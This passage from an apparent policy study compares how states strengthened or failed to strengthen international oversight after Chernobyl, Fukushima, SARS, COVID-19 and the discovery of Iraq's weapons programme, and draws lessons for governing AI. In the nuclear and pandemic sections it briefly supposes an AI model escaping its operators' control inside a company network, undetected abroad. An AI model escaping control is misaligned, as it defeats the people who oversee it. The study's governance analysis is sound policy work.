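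If a state stays silent about an accident that the convention covers, the convention sets no penalty and gives the IAEA no right to investigate or send anyone. An injured state can ask for consultations and, if these fail within a year, take the case to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but Article 11 lets any state opt out of both when it joins. The drafters foresaw that some countries would have to rely on their own instruments, so a state without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible.

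The duty also does not require governments to inform the public. Liberatore, who compared the responses of France, Germany and Italy to Chernobyl, reports in *Learning from Chornobyl* that the French authorities released little information and took no precautionary measures, and that the French media supported this policy for about two weeks. In September France's delegate, speaking about the Soviet Union, told the conference that secrecy was "the worst policy".

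### What governments refused in 1986

Some governments wanted to go much further than notification. At the special session, Austria's foreign minister asked for binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could check, and suggested that the agency's inspections for hidden weapons work also cover the safety of power plants. West Germany proposed making the IAEA's safety recommendations mandatory and having all states accept regular inspections by its review teams. Either plan would have put reactor safety on rung 4. The Soviet Union called for an international safety regime, but the proposals its delegate listed did not include visits by outside inspectors.

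Blix thought governments should seriously consider making some basic rules mandatory, and said the review missions could become more regular. He also explained that these missions were very different from weapons inspections, where the agency decided when to come and the state was legally obliged to let it in. A safety team went only where it was invited.

Britain's delegate said that an international inspectorate, or even a European one, was impossible because reactors differed too much, inspectors spoke different languages, and they needed to be permanently near the plants. These objections are fair against a permanent corps of foreign inspectors but much weaker against West Germany's proposal for regular visits, since review teams already coped with unfamiliar reactors and foreign languages for weeks at a time.

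France objected on principle. Its delegate argued that a country must bear full responsibility for its reactors, and that any attempt to internationalise this responsibility would dilute it and make plants less safe. The argument has some merit, because an operator who has passed an international inspection may feel less responsible for safety. But inspections by the French state, which the delegate wanted to keep extremely strict, could have the same effect. Canada likewise held that countries "alone could and should" ensure that their plants met the strictest standards. President Reagan's message to the conference also placed responsibility for safety with each country, and the session's final consensus stated that "each country is responsible for ensuring the highest level of safety".

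The pattern of support partly fits the idea that states favour inspections that place no burden on them. Austrians had voted against nuclear power in 1978, so inspectors would have had no power stations to visit there. West Germany and Italy do not fit, because both ran reactors, and Italy invited the IAEA to review three working plants and two under construction. Both governments faced frightened publics, and Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

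The British, French and Canadian delegates did not mention the risk that foreign inspectors would take commercial or military secrets. They were rejecting checks on an industry in which many countries already let IAEA staff into plants to look for diverted nuclear material. Secrecy can therefore have been only a small part of the concern about sovereignty, and the proposals failed anyway. With AI, secrecy would add greatly to that concern, so a single accident is even less likely to make states accept inspectors.

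### Peer review and the operators' association

States did make more use of voluntary oversight. Fischer counts 6 IAEA review missions in 1986 and 11 in 1989, then between 5 and 7 a year. By the end of 1995 teams had been to 69 plants in 28 countries, and among IAEA members with working reactors only Belgium, India and Kazakhstan had never hosted a mission. The missions can only make recommendations, though the agency writes to a government when it finds glaring faults. In 1990 the IAEA also sent experts to places that had been closed before, to examine ageing Soviet-designed reactors in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Soon after reunification Germany decided to dismantle its five reactors, but the change of government may explain that better than the visit does.

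A treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came only in 1994. It entered into force on 24 October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion, and had 77 parties by 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). Each party reports on how it carries out the convention, and the others question it at regular review meetings. Blix had mentioned this idea in 1986, comparing it to the way OECD countries examined one another's economic policies. The procedure does not include inspections, which makes it a clear example of rung 3. The convention is also hard to attribute to Chernobyl alone, because it followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and several years of Western worry about the other reactors the Soviet Union had left behind.

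Plant managers moved faster than governments, forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1988 and 1989, with headquarters in London and a first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. The Option Space traces its methods to the American institute that the industry had founded after Three Mile Island: members evaluate one another's plants and share performance data. WANO shows that a crisis can lead companies on opposite sides of a political divide to open their plants to each other. But it answers to its members and gives no government a right of entry, so it has no place on the ladder. Power companies in different countries also seldom compete for the same customers, so they can show each other their mistakes with little commercial risk, whereas AI companies sell to the same customers everywhere.

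### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to flee. The accident received the top international rating, previously given only to Chernobyl. Ministers met at the IAEA in June, and in September its members endorsed a non-binding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan covered 12 areas, from assessing plants to emergency planning. Regulators in many countries checked whether their plants could survive extreme events. In Europe, as Liberatore notes, experts from different countries reviewed these "stress tests" in the 15 EU members with nuclear power plants, and in Switzerland and Ukraine.

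In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, quoted in full in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). It would have required states to design and build plants so as to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Its last sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants", was contentious. Two thirds of the parties voted in April 2014 to hold a conference on the proposal, and a working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times to prepare it.

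By the time the conference opened on 9 February 2015, the group had concluded that the amendment could not win consensus. The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day. Its aims for new plants are similar to the amendment's, but for existing plants it calls for safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", and its principles guide the parties "as appropriate". The parties promised to describe in their national reports what they were doing to apply the principles, and to review each other's standards.

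Diplomats told Reuters that Russia and the United States had opposed the amendment (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it, and that a harsher convention might put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some governments would have found it very hard to get the change approved at home. He added that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. Russia's delegate welcomed the preservation of the convention's "integrity" (Berdennikov, 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*). Grossi had warned against a split that left two sets of rules in force.

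Wanner still called the result a success for Switzerland in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement by his own agency. This was defensible, because most of the substance survived and governments now had to report on it, but they had no legal duty to carry it out. The amendment itself would not have made oversight more intrusive either. It would have demanded more of plant owners while leaving the checking to peer review, and nearly four years after three meltdowns the parties could not agree even on that.

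### Why 1986 was fast

Fallout explains much of the difference between the three accidents. After Chernobyl, governments across Europe had to decide within days whether milk was safe to drink, and they reached very different answers. Blix told the special session that the limit for radioactive iodine was 2,000 becquerels in Britain and Sweden, 1,000 in Poland, 500 in Hungary, 370 in Austria and 20 in the West German state of Hesse. Officials urgently wanted to know what had come out of the reactor and where the wind was taking it. Three Mile Island posed no such problem abroad. At Fukushima the fallout on land stayed within Japan, according to Liberatore, although contaminated water spread across the Pacific.

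Clear attribution helped in 1986, because nobody could dispute the source of the radiation once Moscow had admitted the accident. But the source was just as clear in 1979 and 2011, so attribution cannot explain why the responses differed. Attribution in 1986 also weakened the case for common safety standards. Once experts had traced the disaster to a Soviet reactor and its operators, other countries could decide that their own plants were safe. France's delegate said the accident came from "a particular technology" and should not call into question reactors of different design elsewhere.

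The IAEA was also in place for all three accidents. In 1986 it saved time because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency could call on nuclear experts and treaty lawyers at once. The Option Space argues that states probably could not have agreed on two conventions in five months through any other body, and compares the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took nine years to negotiate. That treaty was far more complicated, so the comparison exaggerates the point, but it is hard to see who else could have brought both Cold War blocs together to negotiate that summer.

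The best-supported explanation is that the duty to notify required little of most states. The September session allows an almost controlled comparison, because the same delegates, with the same fallout in mind and the same agency to serve them, adopted that duty but turned down binding standards and regular inspections. The measures differed mainly in how much they required of states. The American delegate said openly that the notification convention would require no change in United States policy. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the convention was shallow for the United States, and probably for most Western governments. It required more of the Soviet Union, which had just shown that it would hide an accident if it could.

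Almost every government with reactors also had a reason to want some kind of agreement. Nuclear plants produced about 15 per cent of the world's electricity, many voters had become afraid of them, and speakers in Vienna repeatedly said that the public had to regain its confidence in nuclear power. A quick treaty on warnings served that purpose whether or not it made reactors safer.

### The duty in practice

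The notification duty appeared to work at Fukushima, but the accident was an easy test of it. Liberatore reports that the IAEA's emergency centre was told of the accident on the day it happened, and that the agency activated an alert system built on the two 1986 conventions. But the whole world knew about the earthquake, and Japan's prime minister publicly declared a nuclear emergency that same day, so Japan could not have hidden the accident even without a duty to report it.

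The convention faced a harder test in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The readings pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak had had an accident, and no state has ever reported a release under the convention. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so the state responsible could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for other countries. Italy had objected in 1986 to letting states make this judgement themselves.

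In 1986 and 2017, other countries found out because radioactive material drifted over their instruments. A notification duty for AI would often lack this check. If a model escaped its operators' control inside one company's network, nothing would cross a border for foreign instruments to detect, so a government that kept quiet would be much less likely to be caught.

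## Pandemics: SARS and COVID-19

A new virus can spread inside one country for weeks before any other country notices, so foreign governments depend on what the first country tells them, as they would if an AI model escaped inside a company's network. SARS and COVID-19 both began in China. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, and within two years states had rewritten the international rules on outbreaks. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million by official counts, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet states changed the rules much less afterwards.

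### SARS and the rules of 2005

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The Chinese authorities did not inform the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In April, a military surgeon revealed that Beijing hospitals had far more cases than the government had admitted. By July, when WHO announced that the outbreak was under control, the disease had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed 774.

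China had no clear duty to report any of this. The International Health Regulations (IHR), WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also gave WHO no clear right to act on anything except a government's own reports, though its staff were already finding outbreaks through news stories and the internet. During SARS, WHO went beyond its formal powers by issuing global alerts and advising travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Guangdong and Toronto.

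WHO's members asked for new International Health Regulations in 1995, but the work moved slowly. They adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, after SARS, and these took effect in 2007. The Option Space counts this as a modest result because states revised an existing instrument instead of writing a new treaty. The distinction matters little in practice, since the regulations are binding and have 196 parties.

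The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) keeps the core of the 2005 rules. A state must assess unusual health events on its territory with a standard checklist, and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if an event may be an international emergency. WHO can also consider reports from other sources, but it must then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. WHO offers to help assess the risk, which can include sending experts to the site, but the government may decline.

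The director-general of WHO decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". If the affected government still disagrees after 48 hours, the director-general can consult a committee of experts and declare the emergency anyway. A declaration allows WHO to recommend measures such as traveller screening or quarantine, but states don't have to follow the advice.

These rules belong on rung 2 of the ladder, with additions that make the duty harder to evade. WHO can confront a silent government with reports from other sources and overrule its view of how serious the event is, which the IAEA cannot do under the nuclear notification convention. On-site visits stay on rung 3 because they need an invitation. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, WHO also began organising outside evaluations of countries' readiness for outbreaks. More than 100 countries have voluntarily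 hosted one.

The rules limited states' sovereignty only moderately. SARS had shown governments that they couldn't hide an outbreak for long once doctors and travellers could spread the news, so a duty to report outbreaks took little from them. The rules also let governments delay. The 24-hour notification period starts only when a state has finished its assessment. An annex expects countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but the duty to notify includes no deadline for the assessment.

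### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin

The 2005 rules partly worked in the first days of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. They asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January, and it replied on 3 January. According to an Associated Press investigation described by The Independent, WHO repeatedly praised China in public while WHO officials complained privately that it was stalling on critical information, including the virus's genetic sequence. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 30 January.

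Scientists and governments still disagree about where the virus came from. Many scientists think it passed to people from animals, probably at a market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at a Wuhan laboratory that studied coronaviruses. International experts convened by WHO reached Wuhan to investigate only in January 2021, a year after the authorities had closed and disinfected the market. They worked with Chinese scientists, and their joint report called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Tedros responded that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that every hypothesis remained open.

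In July 2021 WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus proposed a second phase of the investigation into the origin of COVID-19, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data the group had requested. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin. The CIA said in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, though with low confidence.

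Early access might not have settled how COVID-19 began, but without it neither theory could be ruled out, and each government could believe the one it preferred. No agreement since then has given WHO a right of entry, so investigators would also need a government's permission to study a pandemic created with AI's help.

### The proposals for outside access

In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving WHO investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors, which would have meant rung 5. His government also wanted an independent inquiry into how the pandemic began. In May China put tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Beijing described them as an anti-dumping measure, but the timing made them look like punishment, and other governments could see that asking for inspections might hurt their trade with China.

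That month the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, called for an impartial evaluation of the international response. The result was the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel's *COVID-19* (2021), published that May, recommended "a fundamental transformation" of the system.

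Two of the Independent Panel's recommendations would have required states to accept much more intrusive oversight. The Brussels Times' *How to reinforce WHO and make COVID-19 the last pandemic* reported that the panel wanted WHO to be able to investigate dangerous pathogens with short-notice access to relevant sites and a right to samples, and to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. In its own press release, the panel also urged countries to adopt a framework convention on pandemics within six months.

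Once WHO had declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, the IHR allowed it to share what a government had told it with other states. WHO could also inform the public if other information about the event was already public. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* overstated the restriction when it reported that WHO could not publish information about a country's outbreak without that country's approval. But the conditions for disclosure can take weeks to meet, and the panel wanted WHO to act at once. Clark told reporters that "sensitivities about sovereignty" should not delay a warning about a new pathogen.

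Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that governments would agree. Setopati reported that she asked which of them would really let WHO's investigators in uninvited. Hundreds of thousands of people a month were dying of COVID-19 at the time, many of them in India, so governments had good reason to take the danger seriously. The Assembly met that month and adopted neither power. It scheduled a special session for November to consider a pandemic treaty, and that session set up a negotiating body.

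### The American amendments

In January 2022 the United States, under President Joe Biden, submitted the most detailed proposal by any government for faster and more open reporting. The 48 hours for assessing an event would have become a firm deadline, starting when the national contact point learned of it. WHO could have acted on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned. Governments would have kept their sovereign right to refuse an expert team, but the proposal was meant to make refusal quick and embarrassing. They would have had 48 hours to accept or decline an offer, and would have had to explain any refusal to WHO, which would have passed the explanation on to other states. They would also have had to make reasonable efforts, within their national law, to give the experts access to relevant sites. A new committee would have monitored states' compliance with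 the regulations.

The proposal was cautious. Even if states had adopted it in full, a government could still have kept WHO's experts out by giving a reason. It would have strengthened rung 2 and made rung 3 less comfortable, without reaching rung 4.

At the Assembly in May 2022, African governments objected to being rushed and wanted the American changes considered together with reforms that mattered more to them. The Assembly passed only a procedural change, which shortened the time before future amendments took effect from 24 months to 12. It sent the rest to a working group, where governments proposed more than 300 amendments. One would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations. This change would have gone some way towards rung 6, and the proposal gave WHO's critics evidence for their claim that the agency was seeking power over national governments.

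### What survived

The first full draft of the separate pandemic agreement, from February 2023, provided for universal peer review of countries' preparedness and required the treaty's governing body to set up procedures for dealing with non-compliance. The table compares these proposals with what governments accepted in the 2024 IHR amendments and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

| Proposal | Rung | Final text |
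|---|---|---|
| Investigators with powers like those of weapons inspectors (Australia, 2020) | 5 | Neither text includes it |
| Short-notice access to outbreak sites and samples (Independent Panel, 2021) | 5 | Neither text includes it, and a state may still decline an on-site assessment |
| WHO publishes outbreak information without consent (Independent Panel, 2021) | 2, in a stricter form | The old conditions remain, and WHO must still seek verification from the government before acting on unofficial reports |
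| Firm deadline of 48 hours to assess an event (United States, 2022) | 2 | The duty to notify still sets no deadline for the assessment |
| Reasons for refusing experts, and reasonable efforts to give them access (United States, 2022) | 3 | Neither duty appears, but WHO "should" tell other states what it knows if a government declines help and the risk justifies it |
| Committee to monitor compliance with the IHR (United States, 2022) | 3 | A committee that supports implementation |
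| Universal peer review and procedures for non-compliance (draft agreement, 2023) | 3 | States assess themselves, and a "non-punitive" mechanism will make non-binding recommendations |
| WHO recommendations no longer defined as non-binding (proposal to the working group, 2022) | 6 | Recommendations remain "non-binding advice" |

Neither of the two proposals on rung 5 survived. Most reforms on rungs 2 and 3 were weakened or dropped, which is less expected, because a 48-hour deadline exposes no secrets. But many health ministries lacked the staff and laboratories to meet one. For some governments, the deadline would have threatened their budgets and reputations more than their sovereignty.

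### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted the IHR amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting, after talks that nearly collapsed. The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one when a communicable disease is already an international emergency, has spread widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption, and needs a coordinated response across governments. A declaration gives WHO no new right to enter a country or impose measures.

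The amendments also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate how it applies the rules. They create a financial mechanism to help developing countries build up surveillance and response, and commit WHO to working for fair access to vaccines and other products. A new implementation committee, made up of the regulations' parties, will promote and support cooperation, according to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Think Global Health, an online publication on health policy, wrote that the committee would also evaluate that cooperation. The committee's mandate is consultative and non-punitive, so it could advise a state that ignored the rules but not punish it.

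The NUS Centre for International Law (2024), a research centre in Singapore, concluded that states can still agree on matters that are not too contentious, as long as they are not subject to "strict accountability or enforcement mechanisms". What happened to the American proposals supports this, though 196 parties were never likely to agree on the most demanding text.

The Pandemic Agreement took longer. Its negotiators had until May 2024, but they had not reached consensus on the text by then, according to that month's WHO report to the Assembly. They produced a text that governments could support after six more meetings, which are listed in a later WHO report. A committee of the Assembly approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The World Socialist Web Site's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025) counted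 59 countries absent from the vote, including the United States. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

The World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) commits states to improve disease surveillance, laboratory safety, health systems and research, but it qualifies most of these duties. For example, each party must carry out plans for prevention and surveillance, but only "subject to the availability of resources" and in line with its own law. The early draft provided for peer review of preparedness, but under the agreement each party assesses its own capacities and can ask WHO for technical help.

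The later articles, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), set out how far outsiders can press a government that does not comply. Parties must report periodically on what they have done, and the reports will be public unless national confidentiality rules prevent it. At their second meeting the parties will set up a mechanism to consider the reports, which the agreement requires to be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". A dispute goes to arbitration only if the governments involved agree in writing, and after the first two years a party can leave on a year's notice. This puts the agreement at the mild end of rung 3.

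Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement states that nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy, and names travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns as examples. WHO never had such powers, but governments wanted the clause so that they could answer voters who believed otherwise. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), the official announcement, features the clause prominently.

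### The American withdrawal and the unfinished annex

The United States had left the talks by the time of the vote. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. Pharmaceutical Technology noted that the Assembly that May was the first without a US delegation. In July the administration rejected the 2024 IHR amendments, which came into force in September for the states that had not rejected them. The withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

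The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that the amendments would open the way to lockdowns ordered by WHO, and that they did too little about China's influence over the agency. The first claim conflicts with the text, which defines both temporary and standing recommendations as advice. The second is stronger, because the final version dropped the deadlines and site access that the United States had proposed, which would have put pressure on a secretive government. But in three and a half years, a change of president was enough to move the United States from asking for the strongest reporting rules to refusing a much weaker version as a threat to its sovereignty.

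The Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature at the end of 2026. States must first adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. Manufacturers that join the system would aim to give WHO quick access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic emergency, with at least 10 per cent as a donation. Once the annex is adopted, the agreement will enter into force 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, according to a WHO summary reposted by Nation Dates NZ (2026).

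Governments have been trying to settle the annex since July 2025. African states want the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of samples and data, and users to accept binding obligations from the outset. The European Union has proposed combining existing databases and laboratories under common rules, with more flexible access. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an account for the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation, explains that industrialised countries fear strict contracts at the research stage would slow scientists down and push companies to get their data elsewhere. By December 2025, more than 80 states had backed draft contracts of this kind.

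The Assembly of May 2026 gave the negotiators another year (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). At their ninth formal meeting, in November, Algeria warned on behalf of the African group against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The round ended without an annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. The Independent Panel had wanted a convention by the end of 2021.

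### The case that the texts are real gains

Supporters object to judging these agreements by their weakest clauses. The GPMB (2024), a preparedness monitoring board that WHO and the World Bank set up, welcomed the IHR amendments as a very important step and stressed how hard it was for 194 states with different needs and risks to agree. Think Global Health called the Pandemic Agreement a victory in "an unforgiving geopolitical context" and a fair starting point. Tedros similarly told negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need to design a perfect system for all time.

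The reply has merit, because a promise to set aside a fifth of vaccine production would change what companies and rich countries do in a pandemic. By Downs and colleagues' measure, that could make the agreement deeper than many treaties with inspectors. Because of COVID-19, governments also agreed to written obligations on fair access that they had previously refused. The resolution that adopted the agreement urges states to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before the agreement enters into force.

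These gains are in sharing medical products, though, and give outsiders no more access to outbreak sites. The vaccine promise depends on the unfinished annex and on manufacturers choosing to take part. Wilkinson and colleagues find the agreement's guidance on fair access and financing either missing or non-binding. Their judgement that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture seems too harsh for the IHR amendments, which are in force, but fair for the Pandemic Agreement as it stands.

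### Why a worse pandemic moved the rules less

The Option Space attributes much of the failure to the disputed origin of COVID-19, which, together with existing tensions, made quick technical cooperation harder than it had been after Chernobyl. But investigators would have needed to reach Wuhan quickly whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, so uncertainty about the cause did not weaken the argument for access. The dispute did more damage by making access riskier for China, since inspectors might have found evidence that it was responsible for millions of deaths.

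American and Chinese leaders also turned the pandemic into a contest over blame. The Trump administration accused WHO of colluding with China, and Beijing treated calls for an inquiry as attacks. Wilkinson and colleagues think that crises are less likely to improve governance when people can blame particular actors instead of recognising a shared weakness. But the Soviet Union was plainly at fault for Chernobyl in 1986, as was China in 2003, when it dismissed its health minister over the handling of SARS, and both crises led to duties to report. Blame makes an accused government less willing to admit investigators, but it does not seem to prevent a notification duty.

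Public anger at lockdowns explains Article 22 and part of the American rejection. It cannot explain why short-notice access failed. Governments passed over that idea in May 2021, before campaigns against a "WHO power grab" had much influence on the talks, and most people who resented lockdowns were not defending China's right to keep investigators out of Wuhan.

Unequal access to vaccines had a stronger effect on what governments bargained over. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and COVAX, the scheme to distribute vaccines fairly, fell far short. Many developing countries therefore came to the talks to secure vaccines, and saw faster reporting as something rich countries wanted from them. They had also seen that prompt reporting could hurt a country. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.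 The dispute over pathogens predates COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. This dispute explains why the annex is late, but fairer distribution of vaccines would not have given China a reason to open its laboratories.

The talks dragged on while the sense of emergency faded, and this delay is probably why the agreement lost its peer review and the participation of the United States. But delay explains less of the outcome than one might expect, because the rung 5 proposals failed at the height of the crisis. The Assembly passed over the Panel's proposed access powers within weeks of receiving them and shelved the American deadlines within five months, while people were still dying in large numbers.

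Much of the difference between what followed SARS and what followed COVID-19 comes from the rules already in place. Before SARS, states had to report only three diseases, so a broad duty to notify was an easy improvement, and a revision of the rules was already under way. By 2020 they had that duty. The next big step was to let outsiders in without an invitation, a much larger concession, and states did not accept it even after a pandemic that killed millions. Arrangements on AI were still on rung 1 in mid-2026, so they start from a similar position to the health rules before SARS. A first AI disaster could well bring a duty to report incidents, but governments might then find it as hard to go further as they did after COVID-19.

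## Weapons crises and the inspections that followed

Weapons inspectors, whom Scott Morrison cited as a model for WHO in 2020, have some of the powers that governments refused to give WHO. The IAEA's safety experts visit a reactor only by invitation, but in most countries its weapons inspectors can ask to enter an undeclared site and expect access the next day. States granted this power after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had been working on a nuclear bomb while under IAEA inspection. This is the best evidence that a shock can move states to rung 5. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the anthrax attacks of 2001 brought no new inspections, although diplomats had spent years negotiating over inspections for both nuclear and biological weapons.

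### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that tracks their nuclear material. Iraq was a member, so it had already accepted rung 4 when it began its secret programme.

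Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all the nuclear material in the country, but inspectors routinely saw only the plants that Iraq declared, and within those plants only the agreed measurement locations, called "strategic points". *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes how Iraq exploited this. At the Al Tuwaitha research centre, the IAEA inspected two reactors and a fuel laboratory while Iraqi scientists elsewhere on the site separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the form used in bombs. The larger plants were at other sites.

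Iraq could hide some of this work without breaking the rules. A government had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iraq could build several large plants almost to completion without declaring them. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was too impure to fall under the main reporting rules. Foreign companies sold it specialised equipment, and their governments had no duty to inform the IAEA.

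Other governments knew more than the inspectors. At least one suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the 1991 war, and some were intercepting parts for Iraq's enrichment machines, but they gave the IAEA no evidence it could act on. The agency had the right to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, so its agreements included rung 5 on paper. Its staff regarded this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. Before 1993 they had carried out only one, at the request of a new Romanian government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

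### Inspections as a condition of a ceasefire

The inspectors who uncovered the Iraqi programme were acting under UN Security Council Resolution 687, not Iraq's safeguards agreement. The Council adopted the resolution in April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a special UN commission could go where they wanted and destroy what they found, which put Iraq on rungs 5 and 6 at once.

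Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war and was under trade sanctions. Its officials moved equipment out of the inspectors' way, and in September 1991 they trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the weapons programme. When Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed it. Because the harm from refusing (R in the worked example) was enormous, the episode provides very little evidence about what a state will accept voluntarily.

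The IAEA learned in Iraq what inspectors with wide access could achieve. Inspectors there used environmental sampling for the first time. They wiped surfaces with cloths, and laboratories examined single particles, which can reveal that somebody has processed uranium or plutonium nearby. Intelligence tips also led them to hidden enrichment equipment and to the archive of the weapons programme.

### Six years to a new agreement

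Hans Blix, who had guided the Chernobyl conventions to adoption in five months, told American senators in 1991 that the safeguards system needed "sharper teeth". The IAEA's Board of Governors began with measures that existing agreements allowed. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". It also asked states to submit plant designs much earlier. In 1993 it set up a scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment, which developing countries accepted only after the Board made it voluntary and left out verification.

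North Korea soon tested the reaffirmed right to special inspections. Samples from its plutonium plant showed that it had separated plutonium several times, not once as it claimed, and American satellite pictures showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. Blix demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused, threatened to leave the NPT, and kept refusing after the Board reported it to the Security Council. The dispute ended in a separate deal with the United States that froze the plants. The IAEA had detected the violation, but its right of entry was of little use because nobody would enforce it.

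The discovery in Iraq convinced governments that the inspection system needed repair, but not that their own industries should bear the burden. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry, worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl". A German researcher cited by Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that Germany agreed only after President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. From 1993 to 1996, the IAEA worked out which measures it needed, tested them in the field and estimated their cost. A committee open to all its members then negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a summary by American nuclear researchers, attributes the quick final round to the relatively complete draft that the secretariat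 brought.

The window therefore stayed open for six years, much longer than Cairney and Zahariadis's work suggests. North Korea probably helped by renewing the alarm. The Board also discussed safeguards at almost every meeting, so the subject could not drop off the agenda as it might have in a national parliament.

### What the Additional Protocol added

An Additional Protocol supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. The table compares the two.

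| | Older safeguards agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research without nuclear material, factories that make specialised equipment, exports of that equipment, and plans for the next ten years |
| Where inspectors go routinely | Agreed points inside declared plants | Any building on the site of a declared plant, if they ask |
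| Places the state has not declared | Special inspections only | Any location the IAEA names, to take environmental samples |
| Notice | Usually 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours or less for another building on a site where inspectors are already working |

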